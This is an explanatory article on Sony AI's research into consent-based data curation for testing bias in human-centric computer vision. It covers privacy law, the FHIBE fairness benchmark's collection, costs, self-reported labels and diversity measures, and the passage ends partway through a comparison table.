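# Sony AI's research on ethical data curation for human-centric computer vision

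## Why testing for bias conflicts with privacy

Human-centric computer vision (HCCV) is software that developers train or test on images of people. Examples include camera autofocus that finds faces, pedestrian detection in self-driving cars, and face recognition, which matches a face to a known person. These systems often work less well for some groups of people than for others. Since about 2021, a group at Sony AI, Sony's artificial intelligence research company, has studied how to collect photographs that let developers measure this bias without wronging the people in them.

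Alice Xiang, who leads the group, was Sony Group's global head of AI ethics by 2022. The work started in law journals. In 2021 Xiang wrote about how US anti-discrimination law treats attempts to correct biased algorithms. A year later, *Being “Seen” Versus “Mis-Seen”* (Xiang, 2022) described the conflict between protecting people's privacy and making vision systems fair. *Ethical Considerations for Responsible Data Curation* (Andrews, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) gave recommendations for people who build datasets, which the group then tried to follow itself.

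*Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature* on 5 November 2025, presents the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE, pronounced "Feebee"). FHIBE is a fairness benchmark, a labelled dataset for testing whether a model works equally well for different groups, rather than for training one. The web holds billions of photographs, but FHIBE has only 10,318, showing 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas who consented to their images being used this way.

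### Scraped photographs

Training a vision model can take millions of images, and for years researchers got them by web scraping, which means running programs that collect pictures from websites, usually without asking the people shown. MS-Celeb-1M, a dataset for face recognition, contained about 10 million images of nearly 100,000 celebrities and other people. YFCC100M held around 100 million images and videos from the photo-sharing site Flickr. Flickr appealed to researchers because its amateur photographs show ordinary people in ordinary places and many had Creative Commons licences, which let others reuse a picture. But such a licence covers only the photographer's copyright and does not provide the consent of the person in the picture. Andrews and colleagues point out that Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) requires that consent even when the image is public.

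IBM faced this conflict with Diversity in Faces, a dataset it released in January 2019 to reduce bias in face recognition. Observers first welcomed it as far more balanced than its predecessors. Within two months, journalists had reported that the faces came from Flickr. Lawsuits followed, including some against Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which had used the dataset to make their own models fairer. IBM later gave up face recognition, which Xiang attributes partly to this controversy.

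Of the 27 datasets that Xiang and colleagues compared with FHIBE, seven well-known ones were no longer available because their creators had revoked them. The creators seldom gave a reason, but the withdrawals came amid growing criticism of scraping, which may explain them. Derivative copies of withdrawn datasets still circulate.

Apart from the problem of consent, scraped images rarely come with demographic information about the people in them. A tester needs that information to find out whether, for example, a detector misses older women more often than young men. COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes, doesn't include it, so researchers have to guess. For the FairFace dataset, paid online workers estimated each person's demographic attributes from their face. If at least two workers agreed, their estimate became the label; if none agreed, the makers discarded the image. Xiang objects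 that this could remove multiracial, transgender and non-binary people, so the test would lose some of the cases on which a system is likely to fail. IBM's team had avoided guessing race by measuring skin colour and the proportions of the face and skull, which Xiang found uncomfortably close to physiognomy, the pseudoscience of inferring differences between races from physical measurements.

Datasets built for fairness research have the same problem. Andrews and colleagues cite Fabris and colleagues, who found that only eight of the 28 vision datasets fairness researchers used between 2014 and 2021 were designed with fairness as a goal. Seven of those eight were human-centric, and all seven came from the web.

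Before FHIBE, a developer who wanted to check a model for bias thus had poor options. Xiang and colleagues list five: use a rich public dataset with legal or ethical risks, use a consent-based dataset too limited for most tasks, use a private dataset that outsiders cannot inspect, use a leftover copy of a withdrawn dataset, or skip the check.

### Being seen and being mis-seen

Xiang's 2022 article explains why even well-intentioned developers face a conflict between testing for bias and protecting privacy. She describes people as "seen" when images of their face or body are collected and processed to develop an HCCV system. They are "mis-seen" when a system in use fails to detect them, mistakes them for someone else, or labels them wrongly. People want to avoid both, but she argues that these two wishes conflict.

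She argues that reducing bias takes images that are numerous, diverse and candid. Face recognition systems from Western countries have done better on white faces, and systems from East Asia have done better on East Asian faces, which suggests that models perform best on the kinds of people in their training data. Models also learn accidental patterns. Researchers found that gender classifiers were more likely to mistake a man for a woman indoors, and a woman for a man outdoors. To break such a link, a developer needs images that are balanced across groups and settings, and the combinations multiply quickly: three genders, three age groups, five ancestries, five types of scene, three camera angles and two kinds of lighting already make 1,350 subgroups. Staged selfies are also inadequate, since a deployed system has to process images of people who are blurred, half hidden or looking away.

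Xiang grants that a model's design can also cause bias. Her figures for dataset size concern training, and testing needs far fewer images. Apple said it had used more than a billion images for Face ID, its face-unlocking system, whereas FHIBE's roughly ten thousand were enough to reveal biases in existing models. However, testing requires much more information about the people in the images than training does.

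Privacy law makes it hard to collect the images of people needed to test for bias. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act requires companies to get written consent before collecting biometric data such as face geometry, and it lets individuals sue. Facebook paid $650 million to settle one such case over its photo-tagging feature. Getting consent can also be expensive. Vendors quoted Xiang up to $40 an image, and at that price a million images would cost $40 million. Social media companies can ask users who upload pictures for consent at no cost, but universities and smaller firms cannot. Other rules restrict information about race and similar attributes, which testers need to compare groups. In interviews that Xiang and three co-authors published in 2021, people working on fairness at AI companies reported that legal and compliance teams often blocked the collection or use of such data.

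Staying out of the datasets affects how accurate a system is on people like the person left out, but it doesn't stop anyone from using the system on that person. Xiang most wants to overturn the intuition that staying out makes people safer from the system. Face recognition has been less reliable for people of colour, and US police have used it on them anyway. In 2019 police arrested Nijeer Parks, a Black man, after a false match. He spent ten days in jail and paid close to $5,000 for his defence before the case collapsed for lack of evidence.

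Police face recognition is an easier case than pedestrian detection because a ban resolves the conflict. If the police may not use the technology, nobody suffers a false match and nobody needs more faces to improve it. The bans have been local, such as those Xiang mentions in Oakland and in Somerville, Massachusetts. Pedestrian detection identifies no one, so its use poses little threat to privacy, but developers still need pictures of people to build and test it. Andrews and colleagues cite research showing that pedestrian detectors were more precise for people with lighter skin than for people with darker skin. That research dates from 2019 and is weak evidence about current cars, but developers still face the same conflict. A ban on detectors would leave cars unable to detect any pedestrians, so the only remedy is a better detector, and developers cannot show that it is better without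 pictures of the people whom the old one missed.

Most harms of being mis-seen are smaller than an arrest or a collision. When Florida began using face recognition to verify benefit claimants, people whose faces failed the check had to wait two to six hours for a video call. A payment terminal or an office door that fails to recognise someone causes only a delay. Xiang argues that US law offers little remedy for any one of these harms, even though someone who encounters them all day is living as a second-class citizen.

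### Xiang's remedies

Xiang considers five ways to resolve the conflict and finds a drawback in each. The most direct is to make exceptions to privacy law. Lawmakers could relax consent rules for images used to develop a system and keep them for images used when it runs. She sees some sign of this distinction in two lawsuits over the Diversity in Faces dataset. A federal court dismissed the claim that Microsoft had unlawfully profited from the plaintiffs' biometric data, but let the same claim against Amazon proceed because Amazon might have put the images into the product itself. Relaxing consent rules this way would take away people's say over which technologies are developed with images of their faces. A narrower exception, for demographic data that a company collects only to audit its systems, would reduce privacy less. Xiang still thinks exceptions have the heaviest trade-offs of the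 five remedies and would rather pursue the others.

In participatory design, the people a technology affects help make it. This suits a local project, such as a security system for one school. But that system probably relies on a general model trained on strangers' photographs, and the community to consult about a product sold worldwide is all of humanity.

A trusted third party could collect the images on everyone's behalf. Michael Veale and Reuben Binns proposed in 2017 that such a body hold sensitive attributes for bias audits, and Xiang suggests that it gather the photographs too. It would have economies of scale, since drafting a consent form that satisfies many countries' laws costs the same for a thousand images as for a million. It is unclear who would run it. The US standards agency NIST is an obvious candidate, but it has tested face recognition on police mugshots and on images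 of exploited children. Microsoft tried its own platform, Trove, which gathered about 60,000 images from paid contributors, but shut it down in November 2021.

Technical advances help only a little. Software that blurs faces must first find them, which may count as processing biometric data without consent. Models that generate images of synthetic people are generally trained on photographs of real people. Federated learning keeps pictures on each person's device by training the model there, but a federal court in Illinois rejected Apple's argument that the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act did not cover biometric data stored on users' devices.

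The last remedy is a legal right against being mis-seen. It could guarantee a minimum level of performance or forbid a system from performing much worse for one group than for others, and either government audits or private lawsuits could enforce it. Product liability law does not offer this protection, because it deals mainly with injury and property damage, and a product that works for nearly everyone hardly looks defective. Audits seem better than lawsuits, since a single customer cannot tell whether a product is biased or just works badly for everyone. The right would not supply photographs, but it would give companies a reason to look for bias, whereas so far they have faced legal risk mainly for collecting the data.

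### The surveillance objection

Better representation may also aid surveillance. A face recognition system that works as well on a minority as on other people can be used more effectively against that minority, and Xiang herself mentions the Chinese government's tracking of the Uyghurs.

She replies that developing the technology is different from using it. To identify a passer-by, a system compares their face with a reference set of known people's faces. Anonymous photographs in a training or test set aren't used this way, so contributing one does not by itself expose the contributor. In her view, surveillance depends on who deploys the technology and against whom, so it should be stopped at deployment. She adds that the technology's inaccuracy has done little to protect people, as the wrongful arrests show.

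This answers individual contributors' worries fairly well, though Xiang concedes that reverse image search has made anonymous pictures much easier to trace. It is a weaker answer for the group they belong to, because their pictures may make a harmful system more accurate on everyone who resembles them, even if no one in the dataset is ever identified. Her reply then depends on rules that forbid harmful uses, which are unlikely to exist where the government itself is doing the surveillance. The objection is fairly strong against face recognition but weak against pedestrian detection.

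### Sensitive data under EU law

The European Union has adopted the narrower exception, for audits. Its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) tightly limits the use of "special categories" of personal data, including ethnic origin, health and sexual orientation. The AI Act of 2024 made an exception for providers of high-risk AI systems who need such data to detect and correct bias. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, extended this exception to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems and models. Its preamble describes bias detection and correction as "a substantial public interest".

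Article 4a of the EU AI Act lets a developer use sensitive data to detect and correct bias only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, cannot do so effectively. The developer must pseudonymise the data, restrict access and re-use, prevent other parties from accessing it, record why it was necessary, and delete it once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. Outside the high-risk category, the suspected bias must also be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, so bias in a camera's autofocus might not qualify.

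Pedestrian detection in cars probably falls outside the exception for another reason. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms that only a few of the Act's articles apply to high-risk systems in certain products with their own safety legislation, including motor vehicles, and Article 4a is not one of those articles.

The National Law Review reported that the EU's data protection authorities asked in January 2026 for any extension to be strictly necessary, clearly limited and well safeguarded. The final wording largely meets that request. The European Disability Forum (EDF, 2026) objected more fundamentally that the proposal made sensitive data easier to process, which is dangerous for groups who already face discrimination, instead of placing stronger duties on developers. The safeguards answer part of this objection.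 The Forum has a point about duties, because under Article 4a the extension to other systems creates no obligation to look for bias. Providers of high-risk systems do have one, but the Omnibus delayed the rules for those systems, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*.

The exception also cannot support a public benchmark. Article 4a requires the sensitive data to stay inside one organisation and eventually be deleted, while a benchmark is useful because many outsiders can run the same test for years. FHIBE, which gives other researchers the ancestry of people photographed in the EU and elsewhere, relies on those people's consent instead.

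## Purpose, consent and privacy in practice

Someone who downloads a million strangers' photographs usually doesn't need an ethics board's approval, though a medical researcher experimenting on people does. Andrews and colleagues attribute this difference to the rules on human-subjects research, which come from biomedicine and treat already public data as a minimal risk. US ethics boards also may not consider a study's wider effects on society.

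Andrews and colleagues wanted datasets of people to meet the medical standard, so they started from four principles of research ethics. Autonomy means respecting people's right to decide for themselves, which leads to informed consent. Justice means sharing risks, costs and benefits fairly, which guides their advice on pay, diversity and access to the data. Beneficence means doing good, for example by letting people describe themselves. Non-maleficence means limiting harm, for example by removing details that reveal someone's identity. The team, which included lawyers, philosophers and social scientists, used these principles to look for ethical problems in how researchers build datasets, and drew on about 500 studies and online resources to refine its advice. The principles can conflict in practice. For example, FHIBE's makers suspect that their fair pay attracted impostors.

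### A purpose written in advance

Andrews and colleagues ask dataset makers to write a purpose statement before they collect any data. It sets out why they want the data, what it should contain, who may use it and for what. Without one, nobody can tell the people in the photographs what they are agreeing to. The statement also guards against "purpose creep", in which data that people gave for one use is used for another. Researchers already document their datasets, but they do so after collection, when they can fit the stated purpose to the data they have.

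Outsiders could review the statement too. Over 300 journals accept "registered reports", approving a study's plan before the results exist. Andrews and colleagues suggest the same for datasets, partly because early acceptance would make it less risky to spend money on consent.

One of Sony AI's examples shows why consent alone is insufficient. Researchers who obtained informed consent trained a model to tell Uyghur, Korean and Tibetan faces apart, and critics objected that it could help the Chinese government watch the Uyghurs. A reviewer who read that purpose could have objected before anyone took part.

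A purpose statement doesn't bind the people who later download the data, so FHIBE adds terms of use. Users must register and may use the images only to measure or reduce bias. They may not try to identify anyone or train models on the images, except for tools that mitigate bias. The training ban keeps bias tests valid, since a model trained on the images could score too well on them. It also keeps participants' faces out of image generators. Enforcing such terms is harder. *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets* (Zhao, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 30 people who had built fair datasets, in which interviewees complained that they couldn't track who used their data or how.

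### Informed consent and its hard cases

Informed consent has three elements. The person must know enough about the project to decide (information), the explanation must be understandable (comprehension), and nobody may coerce or unduly influence them (voluntariness). Andrews and colleagues take voluntariness to include the right to withdraw later.

Photographs with Creative Commons licences don't meet the standards for purpose, consent or privacy, because the person in the picture may not know that it exists. In *Regulating Facial Processing Technologies*, Yew and Xiang (2022) describe how Microsoft and Amazon defended their use of IBM's Diversity in Faces dataset by arguing that Illinois's consent rule didn't apply to people with whom they had no relationship. The court disagreed, since the rule also covers a company that gets biometric data "in some other way". Yew and Xiang ask what a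 company could reasonably do to get consent from strangers on Flickr, or whether such photographs are off limits. It seems more realistic to treat most of them as off limits.

Some datasets let people opt out instead. The makers of FFHQ, a collection of faces gathered without consent, let people ask for removal. Andrews and colleagues call this option hollow because people who never agreed to be in a dataset may not know they are in it. To find out, they would have to keep track of datasets that are mainly open to approved researchers.

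Children can't give legal consent, so a guardian must. Andrews and colleagues add that the child should also assent, after an explanation suited to their age, and that a child's refusal should override the guardian's permission. They recommend the same for adults whose disability or illness seriously limits their ability to protect themselves. FHIBE avoided these cases by accepting only adults who could legally enter contracts. This is the safer choice for children, but it means developers can't use FHIBE to test whether a system works worse on them.

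Money can also undermine consent. Andrews and colleagues mention that some people trying to reduce racial bias in data approached homeless people of colour for their images. Someone who needs the money may accept such an offer even if taking part is against their interests. The researchers therefore recommend treating vulnerability as a matter of degree and judging it by a person's circumstances, rather than by whether they belong to a listed group.

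### When a photograph becomes biometric data

Andrews and colleagues also give a legal reason for asking for consent, writing that the GDPR requires it because it treats images containing faces as biometric data. This is too broad. They cite Article 4(11), which defines consent, but Article 4(14) defines biometric data, and it covers data "resulting from specific technical processing" that allows or confirms someone's unique identification. It gives facial images as an example, which may explain the mistake. But Recital 51 (reproduced in VeraSafe's *Recital 51 Protecting sensitive personal data*) adds that photographs count only when processed by technical means that allow such identification. An answer published by Ireland's parliament, the Oireachtas (2018), applied this to the country's Public Services Card and concluded that printing an ordinary photograph on it did not involve biometric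 data.

A picture of a recognisable person is personal data, so a collector in the EU needs a legal basis for using it. Andrews and colleagues acknowledge that consent is only one possible basis. Whether stricter rules apply depends on how the collector uses the picture. Testing face verification, which checks whether two pictures show the same person, probably makes the pictures biometric data, while testing a pedestrian detector probably doesn't, because it identifies nobody. FHIBE needed a strong legal basis because it supports face verification and records people's ancestry, which is itself sensitive data.

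Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act protects retina and iris scans, fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of hand or face geometry, according to Liu (2024) in *Ninth Circuit Finds That Facebook's "Face Signature" Technology Does Not Violate Illinois*. The act excludes photographs, so a company may republish a stranger's public portrait but needs consent to scan the face in it.

### Hiding bystanders

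Photographs taken in public often include people who never consented. The usual remedy is to blur their faces, but this may not hide their identity. Andrews and colleagues cite experiments in which software used the rest of the body to identify people with blurred or covered faces more often than chance. Tattoos, clothing and number plates can reveal who someone is, as can the time and location stored in the image file. Automatic blurring also protects people with darker skin less well if the detector misses them more often.

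Illinois law may restrict even the blurring of faces. The makers of ImageNet, a large collection of pictures for training object recognition, released a version with blurred faces. They found the faces with Amazon's Rekognition service, which looks for eyes, noses and mouths, and then had online workers refine the results. Yew and Xiang point out that if the positions of those features count as a scan of face geometry, blurring someone's face could require that person's written consent, a reading they describe as the law "taken to the extreme". Companies had settled most cases before a court could decide such questions.

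Courts have since made that reading less likely. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, a federal appeals court ruled in *Zellmer v. Meta* in 2024 that data must be capable of identifying someone to count as a biometric identifier. Facebook's "face signatures", strings of numbers that represent a face, could be used to predict age and gender but not identity, so the act didn't cover them. *Facebook Defeats BIPA Face-Scanning Lawsuit* (2024), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, criticises the judges for confusing data that identifies a person with data that can be used to identify one.

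Judges in Illinois have considered the same capability and reached different decisions. BeautyMatter reports that in 2024 a judge dismissed a case against the cosmetics company Estée Lauder because the plaintiff had not shown that the company could identify customers from their face scans. Wood (2026) reports in *MAC Must Face Customer's Makeup Try-On BIPA Suit* that in June 2026 another judge let a similar case against Estée Lauder's subsidiary MAC go ahead because the customer had plausibly claimed that MAC could do so. Researchers who blur anonymous passers-by would rarely be able to name them, so a similar claim against the researchers would probably fail on this ground.

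The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, has also reduced the legal risk. Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026) explains that a plaintiff can now recover damages only once, rather than for every scan, even in cases that were under way when the legislature changed the law. In a case against Samsung, the court held that the act applies only to companies that control the biometric data, according to Mayer Brown's *Seventh Circuit Holds That BIPA Does Not Reach Biometric Data That Remains* (2026). That doesn't help a laboratory that processes faces on its own servers, but it weakens the earlier ruling against Apple that had made federated learning look legally risky. A company that trains its own model on data in users' phones might still be found to control that data, however.

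Andrews and colleagues suggest avoiding the legal question by having people rather than software mark what needs hiding. They also advise removing a bystander's whole body, clothes and belongings. The FHIBE team did much of this. Annotators outlined bystanders and identifying details such as number plates, and an image generator based on Stable Diffusion replaced them with a plausible background. Staff then checked every image by hand.

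About 10% of the images needed such changes. Xiang and colleagues ran four kinds of vision model on the images before and after editing and found no significant difference in performance, so the edits don't seem to distort the test. They also deleted the technical data stored in the image files, published only approximate dates and times, and reported height, weight, disability and pregnancy only as totals. The editing still involved a compromise because it used Stable Diffusion, a model trained on images scraped from the web.

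### How FHIBE asked for consent

An ethics board approved the project before collection began in April 2023. Three outside vendors recruited the participants. Everyone in a picture, including friends of the person submitting it, had to sign a consent form that was designed to comply with the GDPR and covered the processing of biometric and sensitive data. Xiang and colleagues checked that the vendors' project pages disclosed the risks, the pay and the public release of the images to people before they started the task. To avoid pressure, they told vendors not to reward people for recruiting others and to give only technical help with signing up.

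Participants had to show that they understood English, the language of the forms, by answering at least two of three multiple-choice questions correctly. One question asked for a word similar in meaning to "significant". Someone could pass this test and still not understand what it means to appear in a public AI dataset. The test also excluded people who don't speak English, which is a real drawback for a dataset that aims to represent the world. But translating the forms has risks, since Zhao and colleagues' interviews suggest that a poor translation can cause misunderstandings serious enough to breach the terms of consent.

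Participants can withdraw at any time and keep their pay, wherever they live. Xiang and colleagues point out that few paid data arrangements offer this. They promise to remove the person's images and, if possible, replace them with others that match in pronoun, age group and ancestry, so that withdrawals don't gradually make the dataset less diverse. Because users of the dataset have to register, the team can tell them to delete the old images. Under Recital 66 of the GDPR (Official Journal of the European Union, 2016), whoever made personal data public should similarly take reasonable steps to tell others using it that the person wants it erased. No one can guarantee that every copy is deleted, but this system is much better than an opt-out from a dataset whose makers don't know who has it.

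Andrews and colleagues had also proposed giving participants a continuing say, either through an online system where they approve or refuse each new use, or through a board of participants that decides for everyone. Both options would let people object to a particular use without leaving the dataset.

### Pay and inducement

Xiang and colleagues required vendors to pay at least the local minimum wage for the estimated time a task took. The people in the photographs received a median of 12 times that minimum. Paying them answers the complaint that people in scraped datasets get nothing, but it seems to conflict with the group's warning that payment can become an inducement.

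The payments were probably smaller than the multiple suggests. Participants could submit photographs they already had, so the estimated time may have been short. The vendors charged an average of $10.75 an image, and participants contributed about six published images each, which comes to roughly $65 per person, including whatever the vendor kept. That is a modest amount in a rich country, but 71.5% of FHIBE's images come from lower-middle-income economies, where it could be enough to make someone overlook the risks of publishing their face alongside their age and ancestry.

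Participants' right to withdraw and keep the money reduces the worry about inducement, but withdrawing can't recall photographs that someone has already copied. On balance, the pay seems defensible for adults who knew that the images would be public, and paying less would have exposed the project to accusations of exploitation. Ruling out inducement would require knowing how the payments compared with participants' incomes and how well participants understood the risks.

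### Impostors

The pay may also have encouraged people to submit photographs of others, as some appear to have done. The people pictured would then never have consented. Xiang and colleagues removed 3,848 suspicious-looking images of 1,718 people.

An automatic search for copies on the web accounted for only 321 of these. The search missed pictures on social media sites that require a login, and 62% of its matches were false. Reviewers found other cases by hand, for example when a landmark in the picture contradicted the place the participant had named. The team then searched more thoroughly for a random sample of 400 of the 2,017 people who remained. They found 14 online, or 3.5%, and removed them too.

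If the rate was the same among the roughly 1,600 people outside the sample, more than 50 of them could also be found online. Not all of them would be impostors, since people may submit pictures they have posted themselves. But an impostor could also use a private photograph that no search would find. Consent is therefore not certain for every image in FHIBE, though it is far stronger than in any scraped dataset.

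Xiang and colleagues suggest that their own ethical choices attracted the fraud. Because pay depended on the local minimum wage, participants could earn more by claiming to live in a richer country. Vendors also offered more for people who were hard to recruit, such as older people. The images removed as suspicious were more likely to show older people, people with lighter skin, and people with European, American or Oceanian ancestry, which fits this explanation, though Xiang and colleagues call it speculation. Removing these images also made the dataset less diverse in these respects. Photographing everyone in person would have made fraud harder, but the pictures would have been less varied and natural.

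### What it cost

The FHIBE team bought 28,703 images for nearly $308,500 and published 10,318 of them. Quality control, legal services and the data platform cost about $450,000 more. The total comes to roughly $74 per published image, excluding the salaries of the 25 researchers, engineers and project managers who worked on the project at least part-time over two to three years.

The team excluded 6,868 images for poor quality or failure to follow the instructions, then another 5,855, a fifth of everything it had bought, because of problems with the consent or copyright forms. The published exclusions, which also include suspicious images and some minor categories, would leave about 12,090 images, well above the final number. Xiang and colleagues also removed an unreported number of images with visible logos, which may explain part of the gap.

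The dataset makers whom Zhao and colleagues interviewed between November 2023 and March 2024 often lacked the money and lawyers that Sony provided for FHIBE, and money was a problem at every stage of their work. Some vendors kept their pay rates confidential, which made it hard to treat workers fairly. One participant built a medical dataset and then learned that French privacy law prevented its release. Another spent two years downloading files by hand because the source didn't allow scraping. Some stored only links to images to avoid copyright trouble, but the links later broke. Participants also felt that their field gave them little credit for this work compared with building models.

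The interviewees had already chosen to work on fair datasets and came mostly from North America and Europe, so the study shows which obstacles exist but not how common they are. Xiang and other co-authors worked at Sony AI, which had an interest in the subject. Still, the interviewees' complaints about cost and law match FHIBE's own accounts.

### The problem of scale

The most serious objection is that these practices are too expensive for training data. Vendor charges alone came to about $30 per published image for FHIBE. At that rate, a dataset the size of MS-Celeb-1M, which has 10 million images, would cost $300 million. Larger projects could spread their fixed costs and learn from FHIBE's mistakes, but modern models train on billions of images. Even GeoDE, a crowdsourced collection of pictures of objects without personal information, cost $1.08 an image.

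Andrews and colleagues concede that their recommendations, written for test data, may not extend to datasets of billions of images. They suggest that smaller organisations form consortia to share the costs. They also question whether datasets need to be so large, since huge scraped collections have included images of rape and racist stereotypes that nobody had checked for. They would move research money away from methods that need so much data, and they note that companies readily spend large sums on training models while neglecting to pay the people whose data they use.

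This is a reasonable argument for changing what the field pays for. It doesn't show how a company could build a competitive model from consented images today, and Xiang and colleagues agree that ethical collection at that scale needs more research. Their own tests illustrate the problem, because two of the three face verification models they ran on FHIBE's consented photographs, ArcFace and CurricularFace, were trained on a cleaned-up version of MS-Celeb-1M.

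## Diversity, labels and what the benchmark found

Consent makes a photograph acceptable to use, but testers also need to know who is in it and how it was taken. Andrews and colleagues call for diversity in the people photographed, their surroundings and the cameras. Surroundings and cameras matter because testers can confuse their effects with bias. A model that performs poorly in dim light may fail more often on people with darker skin. If one group appears mostly in pictures from cheap phones, testers could mistake the phones' faults for bias against that group. FHIBE therefore records the lighting, weather, scene and camera model for each picture.

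### Why participants label themselves

Annotators often guess wrongly, which can hurt the people they label. Make-up and facial expression change how old someone looks, and annotators are less accurate about people outside their own demographic group. In MIAP, a set of labels for people in Google's Open Images collection, 40.2% of the people have no age group because annotators couldn't tell. Gender and race are even harder to label because they aren't simply visible. Andrews and colleagues point out that FairFace's labels for "physical race" use categories from the US Census Bureau, which describes them as social.

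FHIBE's participants supplied most of the labels themselves. Annotators marked only what they could see and record more consistently, such as body outlines and the angle of the head. Hutiri and Hoag (2025) acknowledge in the dataset's official documentation, *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet*, that the team couldn't check labels such as age and pronouns. The impostors are therefore a problem for accuracy as well as consent, because anyone who submitted a stranger's photograph also had to invent the stranger's age and ancestry.

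FHIBE records people's pronouns instead of their gender. Xiang and colleagues argue that people usually share their pronouns openly, whereas publishing their gender identity or sex could put them at risk. Pronouns don't reliably match anything visible in a photo, but the team argues that gender and sex don't either. That is fair, but the tests still treat pronouns as a stand-in for gender. For example, when testing the image model CLIP, the team paired "she/her/hers" with phrases such as "a photo of a female person".

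Ancestry replaces race and ethnicity, which countries define differently and redefine over time. Participants chose one or more of the United Nations' five world regions and could also choose smaller subregions, such as Eastern Africa. Andrews and colleagues suggest asking where a person's great-grandparents came from. The question makes sense in any country but works poorly for some people. A Black American and a white American whose great-grandparents all lived in the United States could both reasonably choose Northern America, so the label would not separate two groups that American fairness tests usually compare. Xiang and colleagues concede that some people don't know their family history and that ancestry may not match appearance.

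Participants gave their exact age in years, because datasets use different age bands and a tester can group exact ages to match any of them. They also described observable traits, such as hair type and eye colour, and things people choose, such as hairstyle. A model works only from appearance, so these traits can help a tester find what causes its errors.

Fixed lists leave some people without a fitting answer, so Andrews and colleagues recommend adding a free-text option. They advise against calling it "other" because that label marks people as outsiders. FHIBE let participants write their own answers, but to protect their privacy, the dataset's users see only "Not listed". The written answers can therefore improve future questionnaires but not current tests. Participants labelled everything except ancestry separately for each image, because age, hair and pronouns can change between photographs.

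Although participants consented to be in FHIBE, its makers published disability data only as totals to protect their privacy. A developer therefore can't use the labels to check whether a pedestrian detector misses people who have difficulty walking.

### Skin colour

FHIBE sorts skin tone into the six types of the Fitzpatrick scale, which describes how skin burns and tans in the sun. Thong, Joniak and Xiang (2023) explain in *Beyond Skin Tone* that the scale began with four types for white people and later gained types for brown and darker skin. They object that it runs only from light to dark, whereas skin also varies from red to yellow.

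They measured skin tone and hue from the skin pixels in photographs, using CIELAB, a standard way of describing colour. CIELAB gives each colour a lightness L\* from 0 (black) to 100 (white), a position a\* between green and red, and a position b\* between blue and yellow. They used L\* to measure skin tone and the hue angle, h\* = arctan(b\*/a\*), to measure hue, with 0° for red and 90° for yellow. They counted skin as light above a lightness of 60 and as yellow above a hue angle of 55°.

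In CelebAMask-HQ, which has 30,000 celebrity portraits, 47% of the faces had light, red skin and only 6% had dark, yellow skin. In FFHQ, which has 70,000 faces, the figures were 53% and 5%. Two image generators trained on FFHQ reproduced almost the same imbalance. Thong and colleagues also found that classifiers were more likely to classify people with redder skin as smiling, a bias that a light-to-dark scale would miss.

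Thong and colleagues prefer a calculated score for apparent skin colour to anyone's judgement, including the pictured person's own. Apparent skin colour is the colour in the picture, which changes with the lighting, so a calculated score suits it, though one wouldn't work for pronouns or ancestry. FHIBE's quality checks support this preference. When Sony's reviewers relabelled apparent skin tone, their agreement with the original labels was only about 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with at least 0.96 for the positions of body points. FHIBE has no hue label, but it marks which pixels show facial skin, so users could calculate hue themselves.

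### Measuring diversity

Dataset makers often call their data diverse without defining the word. Zhao, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, reviewed 135 image and text datasets that their makers presented as diverse. Only 53% of the makers explained why they needed diverse data. In 58 cases diversity meant variety in what the data contained, such as objects or viewpoints. Other makers meant variety in the sources, the topics, the people shown or, in two cases, the annotators. "Diverse weather" meant nine categories in one dataset and three in another. The problem persists, according to *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models* (2026).

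Zhao and colleagues recommend that dataset creators follow a method from the social sciences by defining the kind of diversity they want, choosing something observable to count, and then checking whether the finished dataset matches the definition. They reject the common assumption that a larger dataset is automatically more diverse.

FHIBE's makers set a target of roughly equal numbers of people in 50 groups based on age, pronouns and ancestry, but missed it. Hutiri and Hoag first call FHIBE "demographically balanced", then acknowledge that it has too many young people and people of African and Asian ancestry, and too few older people and people with lighter skin. The person-detection test has 6,057 labelled appearances of people aged 18 to 29 and only 484 of people aged 60 or over.

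Images taken in Africa make up 44.7% of the benchmark and those taken in Europe 4.4%, whereas an estimated 3% of COCO's images come from Africa and 48.3% from North America. This imbalance isn't a serious fault, because a fairness benchmark needs enough people in each group to compare them and doesn't have to match the makeup of the world's population.

Small groups are a bigger problem. FHIBE has 1,234 intersectional groups, each made up of people who share the same combination of pronouns, age band, ancestry subregion and skin tone. The groups range from one image to 1,129, with a median of nine. Participants contributed about six images each, so a typical group may contain only one or two people.

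FHIBE leaves out children and people who failed its English test. Hutiri and Hoag add that the team excluded residents of mainland China, countries under US sanctions, and California, Illinois, Texas and Washington, which together have more than a quarter of the US population. Andrews and colleagues had advised against automatically detecting bystanders' faces in the same four states, so biometric privacy laws are the likely reason for excluding them, even though FHIBE was designed around consent.

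Xiang and colleagues compared visual variety using the Vendi score, which estimates how many completely different images would be as varied as the dataset. An image model turns each of the n images into a list of numbers. Comparing every pair of lists gives a table of image similarities, K, in which each image has a similarity of 1 to itself. If λ₁ to λₙ are the eigenvalues of K/n, the score is exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ). It equals 1 if all the images are identical and n if no two images have any similarity.

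The comparison included FACET, a fairness benchmark of about 32,000 images collected without the subjects' consent, and Casual Conversations v2 (CCv2), a set of videos collected with consent. The team also calculated scores with the people masked, to measure the variety of backgrounds, and with everything else masked, to measure the variety of the people.

| Dataset | Consent | Whole image | Background only | People only |
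|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIAP | No | 151.2 | 74.4 | 53.9 |
| FACET | No | 93.5 | 62.7 | 27.5 |
| COCO | No | 86.2 | 53.6 | 33.5 |
| FHIBE | Yes | 69.6 | 31.2 | 28.7 |
| CCv2 | Yes | 41.9 | not available | not available |

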